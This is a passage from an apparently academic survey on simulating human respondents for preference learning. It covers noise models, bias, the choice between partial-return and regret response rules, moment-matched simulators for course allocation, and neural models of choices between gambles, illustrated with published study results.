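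If A had always come first, the researcher would have read the whole 1.39 as preference and overstated the preference by 55%. Randomizing the order of the options prevents most of that error, but the bias then looks like inconsistency. A would win 70% of the time overall, which implies a preference of 0.85 instead of 0.90.

Each component needs its own kind of record, and an ordinary log of single comparisons contains few of them.

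| Component | Parameter | Records that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Random inconsistency | β | The same question asked again |
| Lapses | λ | Questions with obvious answers |
| Position bias | b | The same pair in both orders |
| Ties | δ_equal | An "equally good" option, offered over a range of gaps |
| Skips | δ_skip | Unanswered questions left in the log |
| Short memory | γ | Clips with the same events in a different order |

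For example, if a person is indifferent between a reward of 1 at the end of a clip and a reward of 2.87 ten steps earlier, γ is 0.9. Many researchers delete unanswered questions before they publish a dataset, so skips are easily lost. The transplant study described earlier offered "too close to call" as an answer, so researchers could use its records to fit a tie threshold.

### Noise that depends on the options

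People may also go wrong because of features of the options other than their utilities, for example when two clips look alike although one is much better. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, write this as

P(A over B) = (1 − N) P₀(A over B) + N P₀(B over A)

where P₀ is the probability without the extra mistakes and N is the probability of a reversal. If N is the same for every pair, this is the B-Pref teacher that reverses answers. In the new versions it depends on the pair:

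- With similarity noise, N = min(1, 1/D²), where D is the distance between the two clips.
- With magnitude noise, N = 1 / (1 + exp(−k ln(1 + |Δ|) sign(Δ))), where Δ is the difference between the clips in a feature such as the force in the robot's joints, and k sets the strength of the effect.
- With uncertainty noise, N is 1 if the learning program predicts nearly equal totals for the two clips, and 0 otherwise.

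They also combine these, for example by reversing answers about clips that look alike and for which the program's predictions are uncertain. In the experiments, they set cut-offs so that a fixed share of the answers was wrong.

The similarity formula gives sensible values of N, the chance of picking the worse clip, when the clips are some way apart: 0.04 at a distance of 5 and 0.25 at a distance of 2. But at a distance of 1 or less N is 1, so the respondent always picks the worse clip. Somebody who can't tell two clips apart would guess and be right half the time, so N would be 0.5. Any higher value describes a person who perceives the difference and reliably gets it backwards. Repeating questions can distinguish the two, because a guesser often contradicts the first answer and a person with a fixed misperception does not.

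Another problem with the magnitude formula is that, taken literally, it contains a position bias, although Li and colleagues assume that the order of the clips doesn't matter. Swapping the clips changes the sign of Δ, so with k = 1 and a difference of 1, N is two thirds in one order and one third in the other.

Li and colleagues tested these teachers mainly with *RIME*, which treats an answer as a probable mistake if it strongly contradicts the program's own prediction. They varied the share of wrong answers from 10% to 40% and ran each combination five times on three simulated bodies. On the running task with 30% wrong answers, the average score was 473 when the mistakes were random and 182 when they fell on pairs the program was unsure about. When a prediction is close to 50:50, neither answer contradicts it strongly, so RIME has trouble spotting the wrong ones. But on a walking task, the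 average was 363 with random mistakes and 498 with mistakes on uncertain pairs, with standard deviations above 125. With 40% wrong answers on the same task, mistakes about similar clips lowered the score less than random ones did, to 360 rather than 120, since similar clips usually earn similar rewards.

The error rate alone is not enough to describe a fallible respondent, because a simulator can match people's overall accuracy exactly and still mislead if it gets different questions wrong.

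Li and colleagues also used vision-language models as teachers to compare images from a task where a cart must balance a pole. The smallest model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, gave 45.8% wrong answers, barely better than guessing. The program trained on its answers still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of mistakes was random. Most of the model's mistakes were on images that looked almost the same. For the two larger models, which made far fewer mistakes, random mistakes led to better scores than the models' own mistakes, but these comparisons rest on one run each.

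The paper suggests that such models err in ways similar to people, but it contains no human answers to check this against. It leaves studies of how often non-experts make these mistakes to future work. To fit N to people, a researcher would compare error rates between pairs that have the same utility gap but differ in similarity.

### Matching a simulator to a laboratory experiment

All the methods of fitting so far require single recorded answers. Moment matching requires only summary statistics. The researcher runs the simulator, calculates the same statistics that somebody has measured in people, and adjusts the parameters until the two sets agree. Formally, one can choose the parameters θ that minimise

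Σ wₖ (mₖ(θ) − hₖ)²

where hₖ is the human value of statistic k, mₖ(θ) is its value in the simulation and wₖ is the weight the researcher gives it. This works even when the simulator is too complicated for a likelihood formula or when only a published table of results is available.

*Machine Learning-Powered Course Allocation* (Soumalias, Zamanlooy and colleagues, 2022) used moment matching to simulate students choosing courses. Some schools, including Wharton, assign courses with a system called Course Match. Each student enters a value from 0 to 100 for each course, and may add a bonus or penalty for a pair of courses that go well or badly together. The system then gives the student the best affordable schedule according to these reports, so mistakes in the reports can lead to a worse schedule.

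Budish and Kessler tested Course Match in a laboratory experiment published in 2022. There were 25 courses and therefore 300 possible pairs, but students gave values for only half of the courses and entered 1.08 pair adjustments on average. They also compared the schedule they received with several others, and these comparisons agreed with the values and adjustments they had entered 84% of the time.

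The simulator first generates each student's true preferences. A few courses are popular, and each student's favourites come from among them. Courses also have positions on a grid, where close neighbours of certain popular courses are substitutes and slightly more distant ones are complements. Four parameters then turn the true values into faulty reports:

- f_b is the probability of forgetting the value of a course, and students forget their lower-valued courses first.
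- f_a is the probability of forgetting a pair adjustment when the student has reported values for both courses.
- σ_b is the standard deviation of a normally distributed error that the simulator adds to each reported course value.
- σ_a limits the error in pair adjustments, each of which the simulator multiplies by a random number between 1 − σ_a and 1 + σ_a.

Soumalias and colleagues fitted two versions, one with nine popular courses and one with six. In both, f_b is 0.5, f_a is about 0.48 and σ_a is 0.2, but σ_b is 23 with nine popular courses and 17 with six. If a student values one course at 70 and another at 60, a σ_b of 23 reverses their order in the reports 38% of the time.

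They compared the simulator with the experiment on five targets: how many courses receive a value, how these values divide between high and low, the range of the number of adjustments, the mean and median of that number, and how often and how badly the reports disagree with direct comparisons. The table splits some of these into separate rows. The last row gives the median utility difference between the two schedules when a student's choice contradicts the reports.

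| Statistic | People | Nine popular courses | Six popular courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courses with a value, out of 25 | 12.45 | 12.49 | 12.49 |
| Values below 50 / 50 or above | 6.17 / 6.27 | 6.32 / 6.17 | 6.33 / 6.16 |
| Range of pair adjustments | 0–10 | 0–10 | 0–10 |
| Mean pair adjustments | 1.08 | 0.98 | 1.08 |
| Median pair adjustments | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Comparisons that agree with the reports | 84% | 81% | 83% |
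| Median utility difference in disagreements | 13.4% | 15.5% | 13.3% |

The match is close, but some parameters are much better supported than others. The number of courses with a value determines f_b almost directly. σ_a affects only the adjustments, and because students enter about one each, almost any moderate value would probably fit equally well.

Another weakness is that the estimated noise, like β, depends on the utilities that the researcher assumes. Both versions reproduce the same people, but one requires errors a third larger than the other (a σ_b of 23 rather than 17). Neither value therefore measures how inaccurately students report.

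At least half of the real students entered no adjustments, and some entered many, while the median simulated student enters one. The medians may differ because every simulated student has the same probability of forgetting, whereas real students may vary in how much trouble they take. A simulator can match the average number of mistakes but spread them too evenly across students, which would make a mechanism that must protect careless students look better than it should.

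### What the fitted mistakes do to the results

Soumalias and colleagues built this simulator to test an addition to Course Match. After making the usual reports, a student answers a few questions about which of two schedules is better, and a small neural network uses the answers to revise its estimate of the student's values. The program keeps a ranked list of the schedules the student has compared. It picks the affordable schedule with the highest predicted value that isn't on the list, and has the student compare it with schedules on the list until its place is clear. Each comparison halves the number of possible places. On average, 25 of these questions establish the order of 56 pairs of schedules, compared with 25 pairs for the same number of random questions.

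The main test had 100 students, nine popular courses and a quarter more seats than the students wanted. Scores are averages over 500 runs. A score of 100% is the students' average utility when the mechanism fully knows their true preferences.

| Information used | Average utility | Utility of the worst-off student |
|---|---|---|
| Complete true preferences | 100.0% | 73.1% |
| Reports without mistakes | 98.8% | 72.7% |
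| Reports with fitted mistakes | 79.3% | 41.5% |
| The same plus 10 random questions | 79.9% | 42.2% |
| The same plus 10 well-chosen questions | 87.6% | 52.2% |
| The same plus 20 well-chosen questions | 90.2% | 55.1% |

The existing mechanism falls 20.7 points short of the benchmark, and 19.5 of these points come from the fitted mistakes. The remaining 1.2 points come from preferences that the reporting form can't express, such as interactions among three courses. In a test on students who report perfectly, the new questions would have had almost nothing to improve. With the fitted mistakes, ten good questions recover 8.3 points, or about 40% of the shortfall.

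They also affect how different methods compare. A method that compares each new schedule with the best one so far raises average utility to 86.7% after ten questions, almost as much as the ranked list, but the worst-off student reaches only 46.3%. Random questions help slightly with nine popular courses, but with six popular courses and the same supply of seats, ten of them lower the average from 83.8% to 82.9%. The neural network replaces the student's own reports, and ten random answers may not make up for its errors. Whether random questions are worth asking therefore depends on how much students' tastes are assumed to overlap.

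To test how much the conclusion depends on the fit, Soumalias and colleagues multiplied all four mistake parameters by a common factor. Reports agree with comparisons 93% of the time with a factor of 0.5, and 66% of the time with a factor of 1.5. In the main setting, ten questions improved the result throughout this range, but the size of the improvement varied with the factor. At 1.5, the questions raised average utility by 24.2% and the worst-off student's utility by 66.0%, compared with 10.5% and 25.8% at the fitted values. In five other combinations of seats and popular courses, Soumalias and colleagues report a significant improvement only for factors of 0.75 and above.

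They also repeated the work for students whose utility is the sum of their course values, and refitted the mistakes to the same two statistics on disagreement. Ten questions then raised average utility by 9.0% and the worst-off student's by 24.5%. Changing the assumed preferences made little difference here because the mistakes were refitted.

All of these tests use the same experiment for fitting and checking. The agreement in the table of statistics shows that four parameters can reproduce the results they were fitted to. It provides no evidence about students at another university, with other courses or a different reporting form. To test the fit in those settings, the researchers would need statistics from people whose answers they had not used in the fit.

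### Mistakes in the comparisons themselves

The simulated students make many mistakes in their reports but, by default, none in the comparisons. Soumalias and colleagues justify the error-free comparisons by citing research on how little mental effort comparisons take. They also note that Budish and Kessler judged students' reports by treating the students' comparisons as the truth.

This assumption affects the fit as well as the test, because the simulator treats every disagreement between a comparison and a report as a mistake in the report. Suppose instead that students get 8% of comparisons wrong, independently of their mistakes in the reports. The reports must then be right about 90% of the time to produce the observed 84% agreement. The simulator reaches that accuracy with a mistake factor between 0.5 and 0.75. Even a small error rate in the comparisons would therefore mean that both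 the fitted reporting mistakes and the apparent benefit of extra questions are considerably too large.

As a robustness test, Soumalias and colleagues let students answer up to 16% of the comparisons wrongly, which they consider an extremely large share because it exceeds the error rate of the reports. Even at 16%, ten questions raised average utility by 6.2% and the worst-off student's by 13.1% with nine popular courses. That average gain is about 40% smaller than with perfect answers. With six popular courses, the gains were 3.5% and 7.7%.

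The test gives every question the same error rate, as a lapse rate of 0.32 would. A respondent with a finite β errs more when two schedules are close in value, and the ranked-list method probably asks many such questions. Its questions all concern schedules that the network rates highly, and the students' answers match the network's prediction only 50–60% of the time, compared with over 90% for random questions after five answers. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the ranked-list questions could therefore get more wrong answers than random ones and lose part of their advantage, an effect that a test with a constant error rate can't reveal.

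Researchers have since used the simulator to test language models as stand-ins for students. In *LLM-Powered Preference Elicitation in Combinatorial Assignment*, Soumalias, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let a student describe their preferences once in ordinary language. A language model then used this description to answer the comparisons on the student's behalf. To focus on learning, they removed all seat limits. The language model's answers raised the value of a student's schedule by 19.3% over the one based on the original reports, while 20 comparisons answered by the simulated student raised it by 14.2%.

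The new paper says the simulator matches the frequency and severity of human mistakes within 1%. The original paper claims a match within three percentage points, which agrees with its figures of 81% and 83% against 84%. More importantly, the fitted mistakes affect only the numerical reports. Another language model, Llama 3.1, writes the student's description from the true utilities, including which courses complement or replace each other. Real students who leave half the courses off a form may well leave things out of a written description too, but the laboratory experiment includes no such descriptions to fit a simulator to. So in the comparison between 19.3% and 14.2%, the mistakes in the numerical reports are based on human data, but the omissions in the descriptions are not.

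## Which response rule fits human comparisons, and what a wrong one costs

Noise, lapses and forgetting all change how reliably a respondent acts on utilities, but getting them right doesn't help if the response model compares the wrong quantity. Suppose two clips each show a delivery van making two moves, and every move earns −1. The van drives towards its destination in clip A and away from it in clip B. Both clips earn −2, so a respondent who compares earnings picks each of them half the time, whatever the values of β and λ. If the van in clip B also picks up a coin worth 1, the respondent picks B 73% of the time at β = 1 and 99% of the time at β = 5. Most people would probably choose A with or without the coin, so a higher β makes the respondent less realistic when the coin is there.

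### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two rules for judging clips of behaviour. Under the first, people judge by partial return, the sum of the rewards within the clip. Nearly all the earlier work they cite assumes this, and so do the teachers in *B-Pref*. If G(A) is the partial return of clip A, the rule is

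P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G(A) − G(B))))

Under the second rule, people judge by regret, which measures how far the behaviour in the clip falls short of the best available. Let V(s) be the most reward that anyone could still collect from position s. The regret of a clip is then

R = V(start) − (G + V(end))

and the rule is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R(B) − R(A))))

This is still the Bradley-Terry rule, with negative regret as the utility. (The regret in the experiments of Ghosal and colleagues was something else, a score for a learned reward.)

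If the van starts ten moves from its destination, V(start) is −10. In clip A it ends eight moves away, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0. In clip B it ends twelve moves away, so the regret is −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4. At β = 1, a respondent who judges by regret picks A 98% of the time. The coin lowers B's regret to 3, and the respondent then picks A 95% of the time.

The formula must change when chance affects the outcome, because otherwise it would count bad luck as a bad decision. Knox and colleagues therefore compare, at each step, the expected total after the best action with the expected total after the action taken. By this measure, buying a lottery ticket is a poor choice even if the ticket wins, whereas partial return gives the winning purchase a high score.

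The two rules agree in tasks without chance when both clips start in the same position and run to the end, because V(start) is then the same for both and V(end) is zero. They also hardly differ for single chatbot replies, where the person judges one step at a time. The choice between them matters for clips cut from a longer activity, such as driving or a conversation with many turns.

### What people did in the delivery task

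To find out which rule people follow, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and taught them a game about driving a delivery van on a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50 and hitting a sheep cost $50. Each move cost $1 on ordinary road and $2 on brick, and some squares held a coin worth $1 or a roadblock that cost $1. Participants first drove the van, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move clips. Because the researchers had set the rewards, they could calculate the partial return and regret of every clip.

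They discarded 58 participants who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. This left 50 people and 1,812 answers. The sample therefore represents attentive people who understood the game and judged by assigned rewards rather than their own.

The researchers scored each rule by its average loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the person's actual answer. For each rule, they fitted one number, the scale of the rewards, which has the same effect as β. They then measured the loss on answers left out of the fit. Guessing gives a loss of 0.69, which corresponds to a typical probability of 50% for the person's answer. Partial return had a loss of 0.62 (54%) and regret 0.57 (57%).

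Over 1,812 answers, this small difference adds up to about 91 units of log-likelihood, far more than chance would produce if the answers were independent. Neither rule predicts people well, but part of the loss is unavoidable because participants could answer "same". The researchers counted that answer as half a vote for each clip, and no rule can achieve a loss below 0.69 on it. They also deliberately included many pairs on which the rules disagree, so the advantage of regret might be smaller on randomly chosen clips.

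A second test didn't depend on the exact form of either rule. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people tended to prefer the clip in which the van's position improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3. If they had judged by partial return alone, there would have been no such correlation.

Knox and colleagues then divided the answers into sets of different sizes, learned a reward function from each set under each rule, and measured how well a van would do if it followed that function perfectly. On their scale, random driving scores 0 and the best possible driving scores 1, and they called anything above 0.9 near-optimal. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret rule reached this level more often. With about 180 answers or more, both rules always reached it, although the regret rule usually scored slightly higher. So the wrong rule mainly increased the number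 of answers needed to reach near-optimal driving.

Partial return did better here than in the first version of the experiment. That version used only the 1,437 answers from the first round of data collection, and partial return produced vans that did worse than random driving, while regret always produced near-optimal ones. The researchers collected the other 375 answers solely to help partial return.

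If a respondent judges by partial return, adding the same amount to every step's reward doesn't change its answers about clips of equal length, because both clips gain equally. But raising the reward per move from −1 to +1 makes it best never to reach the destination. The respondent can't reveal which reward is right, however many questions it answers. Knox and colleagues prove that one that judges by regret does reveal this, given unlimited answers.

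The regret rule also has drawbacks. It assumes that people can tell good behaviour from the best available, which is less plausible where they have little expertise. The delivery game was a fairly hard test of this assumption, since its designers wanted bad moves to be obvious and the best route difficult to find. A simulator that uses regret also needs V for every position, so its author has to solve the task before the simulator can answer questions about it.

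Researchers don't have to choose one rule outright. Knox and colleagues also describe a more general one, in which the utility of a clip is

w₁V(start) + w₂G + w₃V(end)

A person who ignores the starting position would have weights of 0, 1 and 1. Partial return has weights of 0, 1 and 0, and regret without chance has weights of −1, 1 and 1. Fitting the weights to recorded answers can therefore show where people lie between the two rules.

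### How the interface changes the rule

Which rule fits may depend on how researchers ask for the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, used much the same delivery game and tried to move people towards one rule or the other without changing the rewards. In one experiment they displayed each clip's partial return or regret but didn't tell participants to use it. In another they taught participants to calculate one or the other and had them practise. In a third they changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

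| Change | People per group | Closer to partial return? | Closer to regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity shown on screen | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training in one game, answers in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Different question | 9 | Yes, slightly | Slightly, not significant |

The second game in the table involved a spaceship and had different rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a new game tired participants, and participants' reports of how well they could focus support this. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's answers in the new game already fitted the regret rule better than the answers of people trained in partial return fitted the partial return rule.

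Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to count good and bad luck as part of a clip's value. The answers moved only slightly in that direction, but significantly towards the version of regret that leaves luck out.

Most of these groups were very small, so the sizes of the effects are uncertain. There is better evidence that people's answers can shift while the rewards stay the same, since this happened with about 40 people per group as well as with ten. A response model fitted to a log therefore describes how people answer a particular question on a particular screen after certain instructions. If the people in the log were asked "Which reply would you want to receive?" and an elicitation method asks "Which reply is better?", the researcher would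 need new answers to check that the rule still holds. For the same reason, datasets should include the exact wording and the training materials.

Making people follow the assumed rule more closely doesn't always improve what a program learns from them. People trained in partial return gave answers that fitted that rule much better, but a program assuming the same rule learned worse rewards from their answers than from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that partial return leaves out.

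### How a wrong rule distorts the inferred preferences

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that a program makes a predictable error if people answer by regret but it assumes they answer by partial return. It learns how much each action falls short of the best one and treats this as the reward. In the van example, the true reward is −1 for every move, but the program would learn 0 for a move towards the destination and −2 for a move away.

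A van that follows these numbers still drives straight to its destination. In simulation, Knox and colleagues found that the mistake often did little harm to behaviour and could even speed up later training, because the best move can be read directly from the numbers. But the numbers would score badly on a test that measures the distance between estimated and true utilities.

The mistake can also ruin behaviour, because the comparisons don't determine what constant the program adds to every reward. If it adds 1.5, a move towards the destination earns 1.5 and a move away loses 0.5. Driving back and forth then earns 1 per round trip, and the van never arrives. Knox and colleagues tested this pattern in 1,080 simulated runs. Treating the learned numbers as rewards made a difference in only 75 of them, and in 73 of those the direction of the difference depended, as predicted, on whether the van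 could gain reward by looping. Adding clips that continue past the end of the task, where the reward is zero, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked how much any small error in a model of human behaviour can distort the rewards a program infers. They studied demonstrations rather than comparisons. The program uses a model that gives the probability of each action for each possible reward, and it picks the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable.

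They measured the model's error by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the average of ln(p/q) over the person's actions, where p is the true probability of the chosen action and q is the model's predicted probability. If a person picks one of two options 73% of the time and the model predicts 80%, the divergence is 0.014. They measured the error in the inferred reward by the squared distance between its parameters and the true ones.

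Their first result is that even a very small limit on the divergence does not guarantee an accurate estimate of the reward. For any task with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model, any recorded dataset and any such limit, there is a possible person who stays within the limit in every situation and for every reward, and whose most probable actions are exactly the recorded ones, but whose reward the program gets badly wrong. The squared error exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two rewards under consideration.

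One of their examples shows how this can happen. A person picks a number between 0 and 1. High numbers pay more if the unknown parameter θ is near 1, and low numbers pay more if it is near 0. From a single choice of 0.9, the program infers that θ is close to 1. But suppose that people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely to pick numbers extremely close to 0.9. If the affected interval is only a trillionth wide, this quirk shows up less than 0.1% of the time, so the program's model is almost perfect. Yet the observed choice is overwhelming evidence that θ is near 0.

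This works only if the quirk is exactly where the data happen to fall, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. Comparisons have only two possible answers, so such a narrow interval isn't possible, and the theorem doesn't cover them.

The second result rules out quirks of this kind by assumption. The logarithm of each action's probability must be a smoothly curved function of the reward parameters θ, with a single peak and a curvature of at least some positive constant c. This must hold for the person as well as for the model. Roughly, if raising a reward has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data point to a single best reward. Then

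average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence

With c = 1 and the divergence of 0.014 from above, the average squared error is at most 0.028, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.17. The bound on the squared error is proportional to the divergence, so halving the divergence reduces the bound on the distance by only 29%.

The constant c matters as much as the divergence. When people would behave nearly the same way under quite different rewards, c is small and the bound is too loose to be useful. A single comparison of two options doesn't meet the assumption if there are several unknown weights, because some changes to the weights leave the gap between the options unchanged. Applying the result to elicitation would require a set of questions that together cover all the weights. Hong and colleagues describe a simple navigation task in which the assumption fails.

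They also derive bounds for specific biases, but these can be very loose. Suppose a person who undervalues later rewards has five possible actions, with rewards of at most 1. If the true discount factor is 0.8 and the assumed one is 0.9, the formula limits the divergence to 50. For comparison, a person who always takes the same action diverges by only 1.6 from a model that guesses at random among five.

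The experiments are therefore more informative about the likely size of the error. In three small grid worlds, simulated people chose between a nearby reward and a more distant goal of unknown value, with a 30% chance of slipping in the wrong direction. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others undervalued later rewards. In three versions of Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the simulated players misjudged their engines or were still learning. In every case, a small divergence went with a small error in the inferred reward.

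Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander. These players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the landing pad's position using a series of player models that ranged from near-perfect play to this imitation. The inferred position was more accurate the closer the model was to the imitation. This is encouraging, but the final test used a program trained on all ten players in place of a real person, and the unknown reward was a single number.

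### The right type of bias with the wrong strength

The results so far give little evidence about large errors, such as treating a strongly biased person as merely noisy. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, studied these errors in simulation because nobody can assign a bias to a real person. They started with the calculation a rational planner would make and changed one part at a time. Some simulated people looked only a few steps ahead, some expected good luck, some believed they could control chance events, and some felt losses more strongly than gains.

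In one set of experiments, a program had to infer which of 64 possible rewards was the true one from a person's actions in small random worlds. Its score was the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward, so lower was better. Ignoring the person's actions and giving each reward a probability of 1/64 would score 4.16. When the program assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational with β = 10, it could score worse than that, because it gave a high probability to the wrong reward.

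Assuming the right type of bias often gave much better results than assuming plain noise, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Some short-sighted people ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, and others gradually discounted later rewards. A program that mistook one kind for the other still did better than one that assumed plain noise.

However, Chan and colleagues fixed β at 10 instead of fitting it. Fitting β helped with some biases in the experiments by Ghosal and colleagues and might have narrowed the gap here too, but no value of β can make a noisy planner look only a few steps ahead.

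They also found that a biased person can reveal more about their preferences than a rational one. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, and the program scored 1.383, almost the same as a blind guess (1.386). Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently when they cared more about speed, and the score improved to 0.690. This works only if the program accounts for the short planning horizon.

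### What changes when the respondent is simulated

These inference results describe a program whose model of its respondent is wrong. A simulated test can hide a wrong response rule, just as it can hide a wrong β. If the simulator and the method both use partial return, the test can't show what errors the wrong rule would cause. Knox and colleagues had to generate answers by regret and interpret them as partial return to see the failure in which vans never arrive.

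The simulator's rule also affects how many questions a method seems to need. In 100 random versions of the delivery game, Knox and colleagues used each rule both to generate answers and to learn from them. Regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return for every number of answers, with and without noise. A researcher who simulates people by partial return may overestimate how many questions a method needs with people who judge by regret, provided the method interprets their answers correctly.

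The bound from Hong and colleagues limits the error in an inferred reward, not the difference between two methods' scores, so it also does not guarantee that a nearly accurate simulator will give nearly accurate test results. In addition, it averages the model's error over the situations in the data, whereas an elicitation method chooses its own questions. A method that assumes partial return and asks about the pairs whose answers it predicts least confidently will often pick clips with equal partial returns, like the two van clips without the coin. A simulator that uses partial return answers those questions at random, while a person who judges by regret with β = 1 would choose the same van clip 98% of the time. Such pairs could make up most of the test even if they are so rare in the recorded data that they barely affect the simulator's average accuracy.

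## Learning the whole response model from recorded answers

All the response models so far start from a formula written by a researcher. If none of the candidate formulas describes how people answer, fitting the parameters only finds the best of several wrong formulas. The alternative is to train a flexible model that takes a question and whatever the researcher knows about a person, and returns a probability for each possible answer. The researcher doesn't have to specify how people compare options, but training requires many more recorded answers, and the model usually doesn't separate what people value from how they err.

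### Inputs, outputs and loss

The input has two parts. The first, x, describes the question, as a list of numbers for a simple network or as text for a language model. The second, z, describes the person and may contain age, gender or earlier answers, or nothing at all. The model turns x and z into a score sₖ for each possible answer k, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

q(k | x, z) = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ)

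This resembles the Boltzmann rule, in which an option's score is β times its own utility, except that here the score can also depend on the other options, the wording, the order and the person.

Training compares these probabilities with the answer y that the person gave. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −ln q(y | x, z), averaged over the answers, which Knox and colleagues also used to compare partial return with regret. If the model gave A a 70% chance, the loss is 0.36 when the person chose A and 1.20 when the person chose B. The training program then changes the model's internal values slightly to lower the loss. This raises the score of the recorded answer in proportion to 1 − q, so an answer to which the model gave a low probability changes the model more than one to which it gave a high probability.

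If only a group's answers are available, for example as percentages from a published survey, the researcher can train the model to match the group's distribution by minimising the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence, the same measure that Hong and colleagues used. The forward version weights each answer by the share of people who gave it, so the divergence is large when the model almost rules out an answer that many people give. If people split 70/30 between A and B, a model that predicts 99/1 has a divergence of 0.78, while one that predicts 50/50 has a divergence of only 0.08.

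When the model has no information about individuals, both losses are minimized by the same prediction. With a 70/30 split, the average cross-entropy is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), which is lowest at q = 0.7, where the divergence is zero. Zero divergence means the model matches the group perfectly, but its cross-entropy is still 0.61, not far below the 0.69 for a coin toss. If the simulator draws its answers from these probabilities, it agrees with a given person 58% of the time, compared with 70% for a program that always answers A.

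A 70/30 split can also come from very different populations. Out of 100 people, 70 might always choose A and 30 always choose B, or all 100 might be undecided and each choose A 70% of the time. No model can get a loss below 0.61 in the undecided population. In the divided one, a model with the right information about each person could bring the loss close to zero, but training only on group totals doesn't reward the model for using that information. The difference is crucial for testing elicitation methods, because a person's answers to such a question reveal something about that person only in the divided population.

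### Choices between gambles

Gambles suit this approach because a few payoffs and probabilities describe each question completely, and researchers have recorded people's choices for thousands of different pairs of gambles. In a typical question, people choose between an equal chance of winning or losing $100 and getting $0 for certain. Most take the $0, although both options have the same average payoff.

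Early results favoured hand-written theories. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, describe a 2018 competition called CPC18. Competitors received human choices for 210 pairs of gambles and had to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new pairs. One of the organisers' baselines was BEAST, a psychological theory in which a person prefers gamble A to gamble B if

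(BEV_A − BEV_B) + (ST_A − ST_B) + e > 0

BEV is the person's best estimate of a gamble's average payoff, ST is the value suggested by imagined draws from the gamble, and e is random error. The imagined draws represent four tendencies: expecting the worst, treating all outcomes as equally likely, attending to whether a result is a gain or a loss, and avoiding choices likely to bring immediate regret.

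Of the 20 entries, the only one without psychological theory came 16th. The winner fed BEAST's predictions, along with features based on its parts, into a program that combines many small decision trees. Plonsky and colleagues measured a model's accuracy as the number of people one would have to observe before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. That number was about 24 for the winner and 15 for the entry without theory. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 23, not significantly worse than the winner.

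The theory also has to be good. In a separate comparison on gambles with stated probabilities and no feedback, BEAST was worth about 15 people, while cumulative prospect theory, the best-known account of how people distort payoffs and probabilities, was worth about 7.

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) attribute such results to the amount of data. The earlier CPC15 competition supplied 90 training pairs, each described by 11 numbers. A flexible model can fit 90 examples in many ways, most of which fail on new pairs, while a theory rules out most of those fits in advance.

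Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, who had also built the winning entry, found a way to give a network the benefit of a theory without tying it to the theory's formula:

1. They generated about 100,000 new gamble problems in the style of CPC15 and 85,000 in the style of CPC18, and had BEAST predict the choices.
2. They trained a neural network to reproduce BEAST's predictions.
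3. They continued the training on the small set of human choices, with a learning rate a thousand times lower than before, so that the network kept most of what it had learned from BEAST and changed only where people differed.

They call the pretrained network a cognitive model prior, because the theory supplies its assumptions before the network is trained on any human data. The table gives the mean squared difference between predicted and observed choice shares on the competitions' test problems, multiplied by 100.

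| Model | CPC15 | CPC18 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on human choices alone | 7.39 | not reported |
| BEAST | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Competition winner | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Earlier combination of BEAST and machine learning | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Network with cognitive model prior | 0.53 | 0.48 |

The pretraining reduced the network's typical error on CPC15 from about 27 percentage points to 7. The network's error was 24% lower than the best previous result on CPC15 and 16% lower on CPC18. But both test sets were small, and Bourgin and colleagues show that BEAST's error varies a lot between random samples of 210 problems.

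They therefore collected a much larger dataset, choices13k, with 242,879 judgements on 13,006 problems from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The prior helped a lot when they trained on a small part of this dataset and hardly at all when they trained on all of it. Some of the remaining error is unavoidable, because each observed share is an average over only about 16 people and would change if 16 others answered.

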